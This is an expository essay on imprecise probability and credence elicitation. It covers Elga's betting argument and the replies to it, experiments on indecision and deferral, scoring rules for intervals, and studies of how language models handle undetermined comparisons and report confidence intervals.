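Bets can give the wrong order of someone's probabilities if the prize is worth more to them in one outcome than in another. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.4 and dry weather 0.6, but a £10 prize would be worth twice as much to them in the rain, when they would need a taxi. A bet on rain is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and a bet on dry weather 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so they bet on rain. An observer who assumes that the prize is worth the same in any weather will infer a probability for rain of 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57, and conclude that the person considers rain likelier than not. Further bets on the weather won't correct the mistake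 if the prize money is always worth twice as much in the rain. Choices depend only on each outcome's probability multiplied by the value of the prize in that outcome, and the ratio of these products is the same for the person's actual probabilities and values as for those the observer attributes to them. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function only on the assumption that the value of a prize does not vary with the outcome.

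An elicitor can avoid this problem by asking which claim is likelier without offering prizes, but must then rely on the subject's word. Completeness is harder to avoid. It is one of Savage's axioms, so the theorem applies only to someone who, given any two gambles, either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If an elicitor gets a complete set of answers by allowing no other response, the resulting function accurately describes what the subject does under that rule. To call it a belief, the elicitor needs an independent reason to think that the subject had a ranking.

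### Acting on a function without believing it

In *Credal Dilemmas*, Sarah Moss uses an analogy with moral dilemmas to explain how people with imprecise credences can act. A person torn between two duties can act as someone committed to one of them without having discovered that the other had no force. Similarly, a person with imprecise credences can identify with one precise credence function and act on it, even though their imprecise credences don't require that function over the others.

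Moss's account allows for a subject whose forced answers are perfectly coherent. If the person with the interval from 0.45 to 0.65 identifies with a function that gives X a probability of 0.58, the lottery method will return 0.58 every time. That number reflects a real feature of the person's state of mind and predicts what the person will do while that state lasts, but the person's credence is still the whole set of functions.

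Identifying with a function differs from believing it, even if the person bets and plans by that function from then on. A person could begin to identify with a function that gives X 0.50 without learning anything new or making a mistake about the evidence. But if the evidence supports only one credence, a person whose credence moved from 0.58 to 0.50 without new evidence must have been wrong either before or after the move. If the evidence permits several precise credences, the difference is smaller and lies mainly in what the person would say about the status of the number.

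### The argument that everyone has to bet

DiGiovanni's essay is partly a response to Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who holds that talk of unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference once a person has to act. Soares argues that people can ask themselves how much they would bet on any claim that a decision depends on. He imagines a game in which the survival of the world depends on naming the minute that a particular Tyrannosaurus was equally likely to have been born before or after. Nobody has any intuition about that minute, but he thinks a player should still name one as well as possible because refusing would be worse.

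This is a good argument for naming a minute. Soares accepts that human intuitions yield only vague impressions, which people must turn into numbers when they act, and does not claim that the player could have found the number by introspection. So the dinosaur game gives no reason to think the number described the player's beliefs before the question came up. The dispute with DiGiovanni is mostly about how much weight the number should get in the decision. The player has nothing else to go on, but a person deciding whether to campaign for an AI pause has promises, duties and other causes to consider. DiGiovanni thinks these can be better grounds for a decision than an estimate made up for the purpose.

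Someone whose credence is an interval also has two answers to "How much would you bet?" The person in the running example should pay up to £45 for a ticket that pays £100 if X is true, and should sell such a ticket for anything above £65. Between those prices, maximality permits the person to trade or not. An elicitor can insist on a single price for both buying and selling, as de Finetti's betting definition does, but this is another forced choice, so its result can't show that there was never a gap between the person's buying and selling prices.

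### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would never have a range of credences instead of an exact one. His opponents think the evidence can demand a range. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It seems wrong to have any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste, and natural to answer with a range such as 10% to 80%. Elga objects that no acceptable rule connects such a range to action.

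He asks the reader to consider two bets on a claim H:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

A bookmaker offers a person Bet A and then, immediately after they decide, Bet B. The person knows this in advance, cares only about money, values every dollar equally and will not change their opinion of H between the two offers. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Someone confident enough about H can rationally take only one. But rejecting both yields nothing, which is always worse than taking both, so Elga concludes that a rational person takes at least one.

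A person with a precise credence p in H always accepts at least one of the two bets. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive if p is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive if p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions. For someone whose credence ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet is favourable at some probabilities in the range and unfavourable at others, so each seems optional, and the person may turn down both.

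The stakes have to fit the person's credence interval. The person whose credence in X runs from 0.45 to 0.65 would accept Elga's Bet B, because it is worth at least $1.25 on every credence function in their set. If each bet instead loses $12 or wins $13, Bet A is worth between −$3.25 and $1.75 and Bet B between −$0.75 and $4.25, so the person may again decline both and give up a guaranteed dollar. Elga notes that a suitable pair of bets exists for anyone with an imprecise credence.

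Elga then considers how a defender of imprecision might forbid refusing both bets. One proposal is that acting narrows the interval. If someone with a range of 10% to 80% rejected Bet A, their range would narrow to 60% to 80%, and they would then want Bet B. Elga objects that a person would then become confident of rain by putting on a rain poncho, without having learned anything about the weather. The proposal would also be awkward for elicitors, since each forced choice would create some of the belief it was supposed to measure. In the lottery procedure, betting on X against a 0.50 lottery would remove the part of the interval below 0.50.

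Other proposals keep the person's beliefs as they are and require consistent actions. The person might have to plan to take Bet B when rejecting Bet A, or avoid rejecting both bets in sequence, even though each rejection is permissible on its own. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. If Sally has already rejected Bet A, Bet B has the same possible payoffs for her as if she had never been offered Bet A. He sees no reason why the requirements of rationality should differ between the two situations.

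A defender can also require everyone to bet according to the midpoint of their interval. For the toothpaste, this sets the price of a ticket paying $100 at exactly $45. Elga answers that if the evidence is too thin to fix a credence of exactly 45%, it is too thin to fix a price of exactly $45. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he adds that the rule is less defensible than he had thought, because Moss found that people who follow it may bet as no one with precise probabilities would. The three outcomes in the previous section show how. Once the subject has judged B ∪ C ≽ A, the midpoints of the ranges for A, B and C add up to about 0.958. Someone who priced £100 tickets by midpoints would sell one on each outcome for about £95.83 in total, and be certain to pay out £100.

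### Replies to Elga

Some theorists accept that a rational person may decline both bets. Elga quotes the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld, who had heard such a refusal called cowardice and answered, "I am sure that cowards may be rational." Elga admits he has no further argument against this position and asks the reader to imagine the case vividly and agree with him.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. They reject the demand that a person's sequence of decisions should never be worse than another they could have followed. When the bookmaker offers Bet B, the decision about Bet A is in the past, and the person can only make the best decision available now. This is less convincing when the person foresaw both offers, as Elga stipulates, because someone who can foresee missing out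 on $5 has some reason to prevent it. Bradley and Steele also deny that earlier decisions must be irrelevant to later ones. They are clearly relevant for someone who has accepted Bet A, because taking Bet B then turns a gamble into a guaranteed $5.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, uses this dependence to show that one rule for imprecise credences escapes the argument. The rule, maximin, selects the option whose lowest expected value across the representor is highest. Consider someone who has no idea about H, so that the interval runs from 0 to 1, and who knows that they will follow maximin throughout:

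1. If they decline Bet A, then Bet B on its own could be worth as little as −$10, so they will decline it too and end with nothing.
2. If they accept Bet A, then adding Bet B guarantees $5, whereas keeping Bet A alone could be worth as little as −$10, so they will accept Bet B.
3. Looking ahead, they compare $5 with nothing and accept Bet A.

Chandler proves that this works for any interval if the person is certain they will choose rationally later, knows their own credences and will remember the earlier choice. Elga accepts in the errata that maximin escapes his criticisms, but reports that the rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

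Chandler shows that maximality, like several other permissive rules, permits the double refusal even when the person meets all of these conditions. This doesn't make maximality incoherent, because the person is never offered a direct choice between "both bets" and "neither", and so never prefers nothing to a certain $5. But someone who follows maximality has to accept that two permissible decisions can together forgo a certain gain.

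Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that a defender of imprecise credence can avoid Elga's conclusion by treating it as a case of vagueness. On this view, each credence function in the set is one acceptable way of making a vague belief precise. On each function, at least one of the two bets is worth taking, so it is definitely wrong to reject both, even when it is vague which bet the person should take.

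A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, endorses Elga's argument and uses it to reject the claim that there is no impartial altruistic reason to prefer one action to another. But even if the argument succeeds, it does little to help someone eliciting credences, because it concerns perfectly rational agents and Elga allows that several precise functions may be permissible on the same evidence. An ordinary person, or a language model, might have the gap that a perfectly rational agent would not have. The argument also does not apply to maximin, under which the choices of people with interval credences are misleading. In the lottery procedure, someone who follows maximin always takes the lottery when its chance exceeds X's lowest probability, so the person with the interval from 0.45 to 0.65 would appear to have a credence of 0.45.

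### Does everyone have a precise credence?

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) go further in *Consequences of comparability*, arguing that all agents, rational or not, have complete preferences and a real-valued credence in every claim in which they have any confidence. If they are right, an agent comparing two such claims is always either more confident in one or equally confident in both.

Their premise, Comparability, is a principle about comparative words such as "taller", "tastier" and "more confident". If x is at least as F as itself, and y is at least as F as itself, then either x is at least as F as y or y is at least as F as x. The "if" clause limits the principle to things that are on the scale at all, so it doesn't imply that a lasagne and a prime number can be compared for tastiness.

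Dorr and colleagues support Comparability with inferences that seem impossible to reject. If Grana Padano isn't as good as Parmesan, then Parmesan is better. If Sue's invention is useful and Lou's isn't, then Sue's is more useful than Lou's. A critic could explain away the inference about cheese, because "isn't as good as" is an ordinary way of saying "is worse than". That explanation doesn't work for the inference about inventions, which contains no such phrase.

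The same pattern can be tried on credences. Suppose that being confident in a claim means giving it a probability above 0.6 on every function in one's representor. All of someone's functions give P a probability of 0.62, while their probabilities for Q range from 0.50 to 0.90. This person is confident that P but not that Q, so by the pattern they should be more confident that P than that Q. But if the set represents only the comparisons on which all its functions agree, they aren't, because some functions give Q a higher probability than P. This result conflicts with a way of reasoning that most people would accept without hesitation, which is real evidence for Comparability.

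The conflict disappears if each function is a way of making vague beliefs precise. On any function that gives Q 0.6 or less, P is more likely than Q, so the inference never fails. "Either P is at least as likely as Q or Q is at least as likely as P" is then true on every function, although it is vague which half is true. On this reading, everyone has a precise credence, but it is often vague what that credence is, and the interval still describes the vagueness. Dorr and colleagues grant that the word "credence" is vague, like almost every other word. They reject the stronger claim, which they attribute to most writers on imprecise probability, that the precise credence does not exist.

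The argument from Comparability to credences resembles the lottery method. Someone who is certain that a ball will be drawn at random from an urn with m red and n green balls can have a credence of m/(m + n) that it will be red, so for every fraction from 0 to 1 there is a possible person with that credence in something. By Comparability, anyone's confidence in any claim is greater than, less than or equal to such a person's confidence. Exactly one real number separates the fractions below the confidence being measured from the fractions above it, and that number is the credence. Halving the range of lotteries narrows down to a number in the same way, but the proof assumes that every comparison has a true answer, whereas the elicitor only gets an answer to every question. A critic might accept the number but deny that it is a credence. Dorr and colleagues reply that it does everything one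 could ask of a measure of confidence, whatever one calls it.

One argument that preferences are complete starts from the principle that someone prefers x to y if and only if they like x more than y. It sounds incoherent to say that a woman likes vanilla more than chocolate but does not prefer it, and speakers of Irish and Finnish ordinarily express preference with a comparative. Comparability applies to "likes more", so preferences must be complete.

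This conflicts with the sweetening argument, in which someone seems to have no preference between two very different careers, even after the salary of one rises slightly. Dorr and colleagues answer that such a person either has a preference or is indifferent, but can't tell which. They think the argument seems compelling only to those who assume that people always know their own preferences. They also think that credences are similarly hidden, and that many people who can't put a number on their credence wrongly conclude that there is no number.

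The answer is coherent, but it doesn't support forced choice as a way to measure credences. If people can have credences that they cannot detect, the person who always bets on X when unsure might have a credence of 0.52, and the lottery method would still return 0.65. Dorr and colleagues reject the view that credences are dispositions to bet, because someone could be firmly disposed to refuse every bet on a claim and still have some confidence in it. They are more sympathetic to the view that mental states and behaviour normally go together but don't always. A subject who has just said that they can't tell which claim is more likely is unlikely to be a normal case.

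Their logic also implies that no one has cyclic preferences, since "likes more" is transitive. People sometimes choose x over y, y over z and z over x. On this theory, at least one choice in every such cycle doesn't express a preference, and we can't tell which one from the cycle alone.

Dorr and colleagues may mean something different by "credence" than DiGiovanni does. DiGiovanni defines a credence as a weight that a person gives to a possibility because of its plausibility and deliberately uses to make decisions. Dorr and colleagues treat it as a measure of confidence that the person may be unable to discover. Someone could have a credence of exactly 0.52 in Dorr and colleagues' sense but no precise credence in DiGiovanni's, because nobody can deliberately use a number they cannot discover.

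## How can an elicitor detect incomparability?

A single forced choice can't show that a subject was unable to rank the options, because someone with complete preferences could have made the same choice, as Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*. To detect incomparability, an elicitor can add a small bonus to one option, offer "cannot say" as an answer, charge a fee for postponing the choice, offer to toss a coin, or ask the same question again.

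Suppose three people choose between a bet on "a pause would lower the risk" (X) and a lottery with 55 winning tickets out of 100. Ines has a credence of exactly 0.55 in X, so she is indifferent. Carl has a representor whose probabilities for X run from 0.45 to 0.65, so he can't compare the two. Nora's credence in X averages 0.56, so she leans slightly towards the bet on X, but her judgement varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 0.05.

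| Change to the question | Ines (indifferent) | Carl (cannot compare) | Nora (weakly inclined, noisy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeten the lottery | Takes the lottery | May still pick either | Takes the lottery a little more often |
| Offer "cannot say" | Has no use for it if "equal" is also listed | Uses it | Uses it only if she distrusts her leaning |
| Charge for deferral | Won't pay | Pays if he expects to be able to decide later | Pays only if a better judgement is worth the fee |
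| Offer a coin toss | Accepts at 55 tickets and at no other number | Accepts over a range of numbers | Usually declines |
| Repeat the choice | Any pattern | Any pattern | Picks X slightly more often than not |

### Sweetening and repetition

If the elicitor adds one ticket to the lottery, Ines takes it every time. Carl still can't rank the options, because some of his probabilities for X are above 0.56 and others are below. If he picks at random whenever he is undecided, he will choose X about half the time until the lottery has more than 65 tickets. Nora's choices change gradually. Assuming that her errors follow a normal distribution, the three would bet on X this often:

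| Winning tickets | 55 | 56 | 60 | 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Any share | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carl, picking at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nora | 58% | 50% | 21% | 2% |

A bonus of one ticket separates Ines from the others, but the elicitor needs larger bonuses and several repetitions to tell Carl from Nora. With 60 tickets and 20 repetitions, Carl would bet on X about ten times and Nora about four. A real subject may be both undecided and noisy, which would make the change at 65 more gradual.

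Repeating a question without sweetening an option is less informative, because changes in the answers may come from noise or arbitrary picking, and some people vary their answers on purpose. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes et al., 2022) describes experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva in which people gave different answers when they faced the same decision several times. Many would also pay a small amount to have the choice made at random.

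If Carl always bets on the claim when he is undecided, his answers will be steady and he will seem to have a precise credence of 0.65, even under sweetening. The elicitor can expose this habit by also asking about the denial of X. Carl's probabilities for "a pause would not lower the risk" run from 0.35 to 0.55, so he will bet on the denial until the lottery's chance reaches 0.55. His two matching probabilities then add up to 1.20, whereas those of someone with a precise credence should add up to 1. If he always took the lottery when undecided, they would add up to 0.80. The check isn't conclusive, since the total could also exceed 1 for someone with precise credences who enjoys betting on open questions. It also fails if Carl consistently acts as though his credence were 0.58, because he will then match the denial at 0.42 and the total will be 1.

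### Paying to put off a choice

A "cannot say" option lets Carl answer accurately, but Ines may also choose it if the list has no "equal" option. A scoring model that treats both answers as ties will then fail to distinguish them. Anyone who finds the question tedious can also choose "cannot say" to avoid thinking, though a fee discourages this.

Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer ran an experiment in which subjects chose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. Subjects came to two sessions a week apart and could commit to a choice at the first or postpone it to the second. Those who committed at the first session received a small extra gain, so a person who was merely indifferent had a reason not to wait. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) report that preferences were still "significantly incomplete". According to Danan, their measure of indecisiveness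 was significantly above zero and about the same for lotteries of different riskiness.

Danan's interpretation assumes that people are indecisive between two options if and only if they strictly prefer to postpone choosing between them. Either direction can fail. Someone with complete preferences may pay to wait because they will know next week whether they need the cash. Someone who expects never to be able to compare the options gains nothing by waiting, so they won't pay. The second problem is serious for claims about the distant future, where a week's thought may not help.

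Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested whether people choose more consistently when they can defer. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, they took five headsets with similar prices and different features, and showed subjects all 26 possible menus of two or more. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could instead select "I'm not choosing now". The experimenters drew one menu for each subject, and one subject in four won the headset they finally chose from it. Winners who had deferred at that menu lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second.

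About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, and these people deferred at nearly half of the menus. Of the 154 subjects who were free to defer, 71% never contradicted themselves in the choices they did make, compared with 57% of the 128 who had to choose. (An example of a contradiction is taking headset V from one menu and headset Z from another when both menus offered both headsets.)

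Part of this gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the proportion of simulated random choosers who passed the same test on the same menus. The corrected figures are 61% and 57%, which reduces the gap from 14 percentage points to 4.

A personality questionnaire gives better evidence that indecision causes some of the contradictions. Among the subjects who had to choose, 70% of the most decisive third were fully consistent, compared with 47% of the most indecisive third. Both groups made the same number of choices, so the correction doesn't affect this comparison. Among subjects who could defer, 72% of the most decisive third and 78% of the most indecisive third were fully consistent.

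For 81% of the people who deferred, a model with incomplete preferences fitted their pattern of choices and deferrals better than one with complete preferences. In the incomplete-preferences model, a person chooses only if one headset on the menu is better than all the others. One subject chose V from a menu of V, W and Y, and Z from a menu of Z, W and Y, but deferred when offered just V and Z, and when offered all four.

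But willingness to pay for deferral is not a reliable sign of incomparability. In the first experiment, 58 people deferred when the menu had only one headset, so they had nothing to compare. The experimenters had told subjects they could try the headsets before their final choice, and some may have thought that was worth a pound. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these 58 people, though the main results also hold with them included. In another experiment, with money lotteries, they found no significant overall difference in consistency between people who had to choose and people who could defer.

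### Letting a coin decide

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, came closer to testing comparisons of likelihood than experiments with headsets, which test people's tastes. They concluded that about half of their subjects behaved as if they had incomplete preferences. An earlier version, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2015), describes the experiments in detail. In each row of a 21-row table, subjects chose between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour came out. Subjects knew the mixture in urn A, which changed by five balls from each row to the next. Urn B held the same unknown mixture in every row. Subjects could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns" in any row, and a fair random device would then choose for them.

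Someone with a single credence about urn B can be exactly indifferent between the urns in at most one row. But someone whose probabilities for urn B run from 0.33 to 0.47 can't rank the urns when urn A's chance is 0.35, 0.40 or 0.45, and may let the random device choose in all three rows. Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 of their 55 subjects for making clearly inferior choices in the first or last row. Of the remaining 35, 48% used the device at least twice, 29% used it once and 23% never did. Most of the repeat users chose it in consecutive rows, as one would expect if their probabilities spanned an interval.

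Cettolin and Riedl ran two further experiments to test other explanations. One replaced urn B with a certain €7.50. Subjects who were careless, or couldn't tell small differences apart, should still use the device repeatedly, but 90% used it at most once. The other experiment raised urn B's prize to €20. For a person who values each euro equally, this multiplies the ends of the interval by 20/15, moving it from 0.33 to 0.47 up to 0.44 to 0.63, so the undecided rows are those from 0.45 to 0.60. About 60% of subjects used the device repeatedly, and they used it at higher chances than before, as predicted.

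The control with the certain payment shows that people can distinguish known chances quite finely. But a subject's estimate of the chances in an unknown urn may be much less stable than their valuation of a known lottery, so the control doesn't rule out every explanation based on noise.

Some people may also like coin tosses for their own sake. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report a later experiment by Cettolin and Riedl, who charged a small fee for the random device. Of the people who had used it more than once, half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl attribute incomplete preferences to those who never paid, and a preference for randomising to those who always did. If the same proportions applied to the original experiment, about a quarter of its subjects would have incomplete preferences, instead of half. Willingness to pay is therefore evidence against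 incomparability in this design but evidence for it in Danan and Ziegelmeyer's, because a week's delay might enable a person to rank the options and a coin toss can't.

### Why honest intervals cannot simply be bought

It would be simpler to ask Carl for his interval and pay him for an honest answer. Paying for honesty works when a person reports a single credence. Under the Brier score, a person who reports a probability r receives a penalty of (1 − r)² if the claim is true and r² if it is false. For someone with credence p, the expected penalty is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when r = p. A score is called strictly proper when, as here, only an honest report gives the best expected score.

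Intervals are harder to elicit with incentives. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a method in which subjects go down a list of choices between a lottery and rising sums of money, and mark the interval of rows where they are unsure. They then give their best estimate of where they would switch, which determines their pay. Subjects earn the same for any interval that contains the estimate, so the payment gives them no reason to report the interval accurately.

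Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued score for imprecise probabilities is strictly proper. An example with the Brier score shows the difficulty. A report of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the claim is true. Now let Carl report "0.45 to 0.65", and suppose that this report also has the same penalty either way:

- If the penalty is 0.26, Carl does better by reporting 0.5, whatever happens.
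- If it is 0.24, someone with a precise credence of 0.5 does better by reporting Carl's interval.
- If it is 0.25, Carl has no reason to prefer his interval to 0.5.

The penalty for the interval could depend on whether the claim is true, but whatever the two penalties are, either some precise report does at least as well in both cases, or someone with a precise credence would rather report the interval.

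The two matching probabilities from the sweetening test don't reliably avoid this problem. Suppose Carl follows maximin, valuing each option by its lowest expected value. Considering each question separately, he should match X at 0.45 and its denial at 0.35, which together reveal his interval. To reward honesty, the elicitor could pick one of the two questions and a lottery chance at random, then give Carl the bet or the lottery according to his answer. If he answers honestly, his overall chance of winning could be as low as 61.6%. If he answers 0.50 to both questions, it is 62.5% whether or not X is true. A maximin subject who considers the scheme as a whole will therefore report a precise credence that he doesn't have.

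Seidenfeld and colleagues propose a lexicographic score instead. It consists of more than one number, and a later number matters only when two scores are equal on all the earlier ones. Their version, based on the Brier score, is strictly proper for subjects who follow maximin, and also for those who first discard every option that none of their probability functions makes best and then apply maximin to the rest.

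Such an ordering helps in Carl's case. If the first number in the score depended only on his answer about X, and the second only on his answer about the denial, he could no longer use one answer to insure against a loss on the other, so he would do best to answer 0.45 and 0.35. Payments in money can't work like this, because a large enough gain on one question makes up for a loss on the other.

The philosopher James Joyce holds both that credences are rational or irrational because of how close they are to the truth and that sets of probability functions are the right model of belief. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that these views can't both be right. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) cites several impossibility theorems of this kind and sets out to design usable scores for imprecise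 forecasts. An elicitor who uses an ordinary score to reward the subject still has to trust the interval the subject reports.

### "Not enough information" as an answer from a language model

Researchers can't pay a language model for honesty, but they can easily change the answer options or repeat a question in a fresh context. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's stated preferences and asked questions that those preferences sometimes left open. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and OSS-120B, an open-source model from OpenAI, and each received 30 queries of every type. The researchers did not ask the models to report their own confidence, so the results don't show whether a model's own credences are complete. They do show whether it recognises that a comparison is undetermined,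 which it would have to do to use a "cannot say" option well.

One type of question compared bundles of items. If a person ranks pizza above sushi, sushi above burgers and burgers above tiramisu, this doesn't settle whether they would prefer pizza with tiramisu or sushi with burgers. When the person had ranked every item without ties and one bundle was better item by item, all four models answered correctly every time. When neither bundle was better in this way, three models never answered "undetermined", and GPT-5.2 did so 17% of the time. With incomplete rankings or ties, no model gave that answer more than 20% of the time. The models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, and they rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

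Hosseini and colleagues asked Claude and OSS-120B 60 undetermined bundle questions at two temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is), and neither model ever abstained, so repeating the question would not have revealed the problem. Sweetening wouldn't have revealed it either, because the models still preferred a bundle with a single high-ranked item when the other bundle had 20 lower-ranked ones. An elicitor who saw only these choices would infer a strong preference that the person had never stated.

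Another type of question listed many comparisons and asked whether the person preferred one item to another. The answer is determined only if a chain of comparisons connects the two items. When answering freely, Claude almost never recognised that a chain was missing, and with 150 comparisons it never did. When choosing from a list that included "not enough information to decide", all four models were nearly perfect on these questions.

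The "not enough information" option made some models less accurate on questions that did have an answer. With a chain of nine items among 150 comparisons, Gemini was right every time in both formats, so the option only helped it. Claude's accuracy fell from 100% to 33%, because it now often chose "not enough information" when the list did settle the question. If half of the questions had an answer and all of Claude's errors were of this kind, about 40% of its "not enough information" responses would be wrong. When answering freely, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B usually noticed when there was no chain, but they found the nine-item chain only 17% and 23% of the time, and they did even worse with the extra option.

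Hosseini and colleagues also tested what happens when models can't answer "uncertain". They asked whether an item was among a person's top choices when it was part of a tie that crossed the cut-off. When "uncertain" was allowed, GPT-5.2 chose it 63% of the time, Claude 40%, OSS-120B 30% and Gemini never. In another version, the models first listed the top choices and then had to answer yes or no. All four said yes at least 90% of the time, although the question had no correct answer. The listing step may explain part of the change.

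Adding examples to the prompt and telling the models not to make assumptions did not reliably solve these problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet date from 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to their successors. But before interpreting a model's "cannot say", an elicitor has to test that model on questions known to have an answer and questions known to have none.

### Asking a model for an interval

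Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, asked models for intervals directly. For each possible answer to a question, their prompt requests a lower probability, "the smallest probability you consider plausible that the answer is correct", and an upper probability, the largest that the model considers "defensible". If the lower probabilities add up to more than 1, the software repeats the request. Yang and colleagues measure how imprecise the model's opinion is by subtracting the sum of the lower probabilities from 1. For Carl, whose lower probabilities are 0.45 for X and 0.35 for its denial, the result is 0.20, the width of his interval.

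They also wrote a betting prompt, which asks how much the model would pay for a ticket worth $1 if a given answer is correct. The prices for all the answers must add up to $1, so the prompt is a forced choice in that it leaves no room for a gap. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference by asking which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, where England and Wales are both defensible answers. A model that knows this and a model that knows nothing about cricket might both price the two answers equally, but the uninformed model should give wider intervals.

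To test whether intervals behave this way, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini examples of words that a hidden rule had scrambled, and asked it to scramble a new one. They made the correct output more ambiguous by randomly changing letters to lower case, and gave the model more knowledge of the rule by adding examples. With 80 examples, increasing the ambiguity raised the uncertainty measured by the betting prompt and by an ordinary request for confidence, but hardly affected the intervals. With the ambiguity held constant, adding examples narrowed the intervals as the model's errors fell, while the uncertainty measured by the ordinary request stayed high. Both results are what we would expect if the intervals measure ignorance.

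On real questions, the intervals helped one model more than the other. Yang and colleagues measured discrimination by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. They sampled 200 questions from each of three sets, and each question had a single correct answer.

| Model and question set | Ordinary confidence | Interval prompt |
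|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.713 |

The differences for GPT-5 were within the variation between runs, while for Gemini the intervals did better on all three sets. This is evidence that the intervals track the truth, but it does not show whether the model was unable to rank anything.

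Yang and colleagues also compared models' answers with those that various decision rules would select. The best match was maximin, which here means choosing the answer with the highest lower probability. If models also follow maximin when choosing between claims and lotteries, the lottery method will return only the lower ends of their intervals.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a model's stated uncertainty is approximately rational and can't fully verify this. Sweetening offers a partial check. Suppose a model reports 0.45 to 0.65 for a claim, and a researcher then has it choose many times, in fresh contexts, between the claim and lotteries with different numbers of winning tickets out of 100. If the interval reflects real incomparability, a few extra tickets should make little difference between 45 and 65, and the choice may depend on the order or wording of the options.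 Outside that range, order and wording shouldn't matter. If the model instead switches sharply at 58 tickets however the question is worded, it is choosing as if it had a precise credence of 0.58, and the interval it reported doesn't describe its choices.

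## How are pairwise answers turned into confidence scores for a language model?

The simplest way to measure a language model's confidence in an answer is to ask for a number, but the numbers are often uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The numbers also depend on how the researcher asks. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), ratings from 0 to 100 correlated at only 0.126 with ratings in another format.

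Shrivastava and colleagues avoid numerical ratings with a method they call relative confidence estimation. They reasoned that a model may struggle to tell 85% confidence from 90% and still be able to say which of two answers it is surer of. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers every question in a set.
2. For each question, the software picks another question at random and shows the model both questions with its answers.
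3. The model names the question it is more confident of having answered correctly. This is a forced choice, because the prompt doesn't offer "equally confident". Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to 15 times for each question, with different opponents.
4. A rating algorithm treats the questions as players and the choices as match results, and calculates a score for each question.

A set of 250 questions has 31,125 possible pairs, and 15 matches per question cover at most 12% of them. The algorithm therefore has to compare most pairs indirectly, through other questions that both were matched against. It also has to handle contradictory choices, such as preferring question 1 to question 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1.

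### Bradley–Terry, Elo and TrueSkill

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength s. The chance that item i beats item j is:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, also give an equivalent form, in which each item's score u is the logarithm of its strength:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

The odds that i beats j are sᵢ to sⱼ, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Suppose item 1 beats item 2 in 8 of 10 trials, and item 2 beats item 3 in 7 of 10. The odds are 4 to 1 and 7 to 3, so the odds that item 1 beats item 3 are their product, 28 to 3. The model therefore predicts that item 1 will win 28 of 31 trials against item 3, or about 90%, even though nobody has compared the two. The strengths are in the ratio 28 : 7 : 3. If item 3 has a score of 0, item 2 has 0.85 and item 1 has 2.23.

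With only ten trials per pair, this prediction is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 99%. More trials would narrow the interval, as would matches against other items. Some chain of matches must connect every item to every other, or the data can't show how unconnected groups compare.

A researcher could score each item by its share of wins, but that ignores the strength of its opponents. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a test by Liusie and others of this method against Bradley–Terry. The two performed almost identically when every pair had been compared, but Bradley–Terry did slightly but consistently better when only some pairs had.

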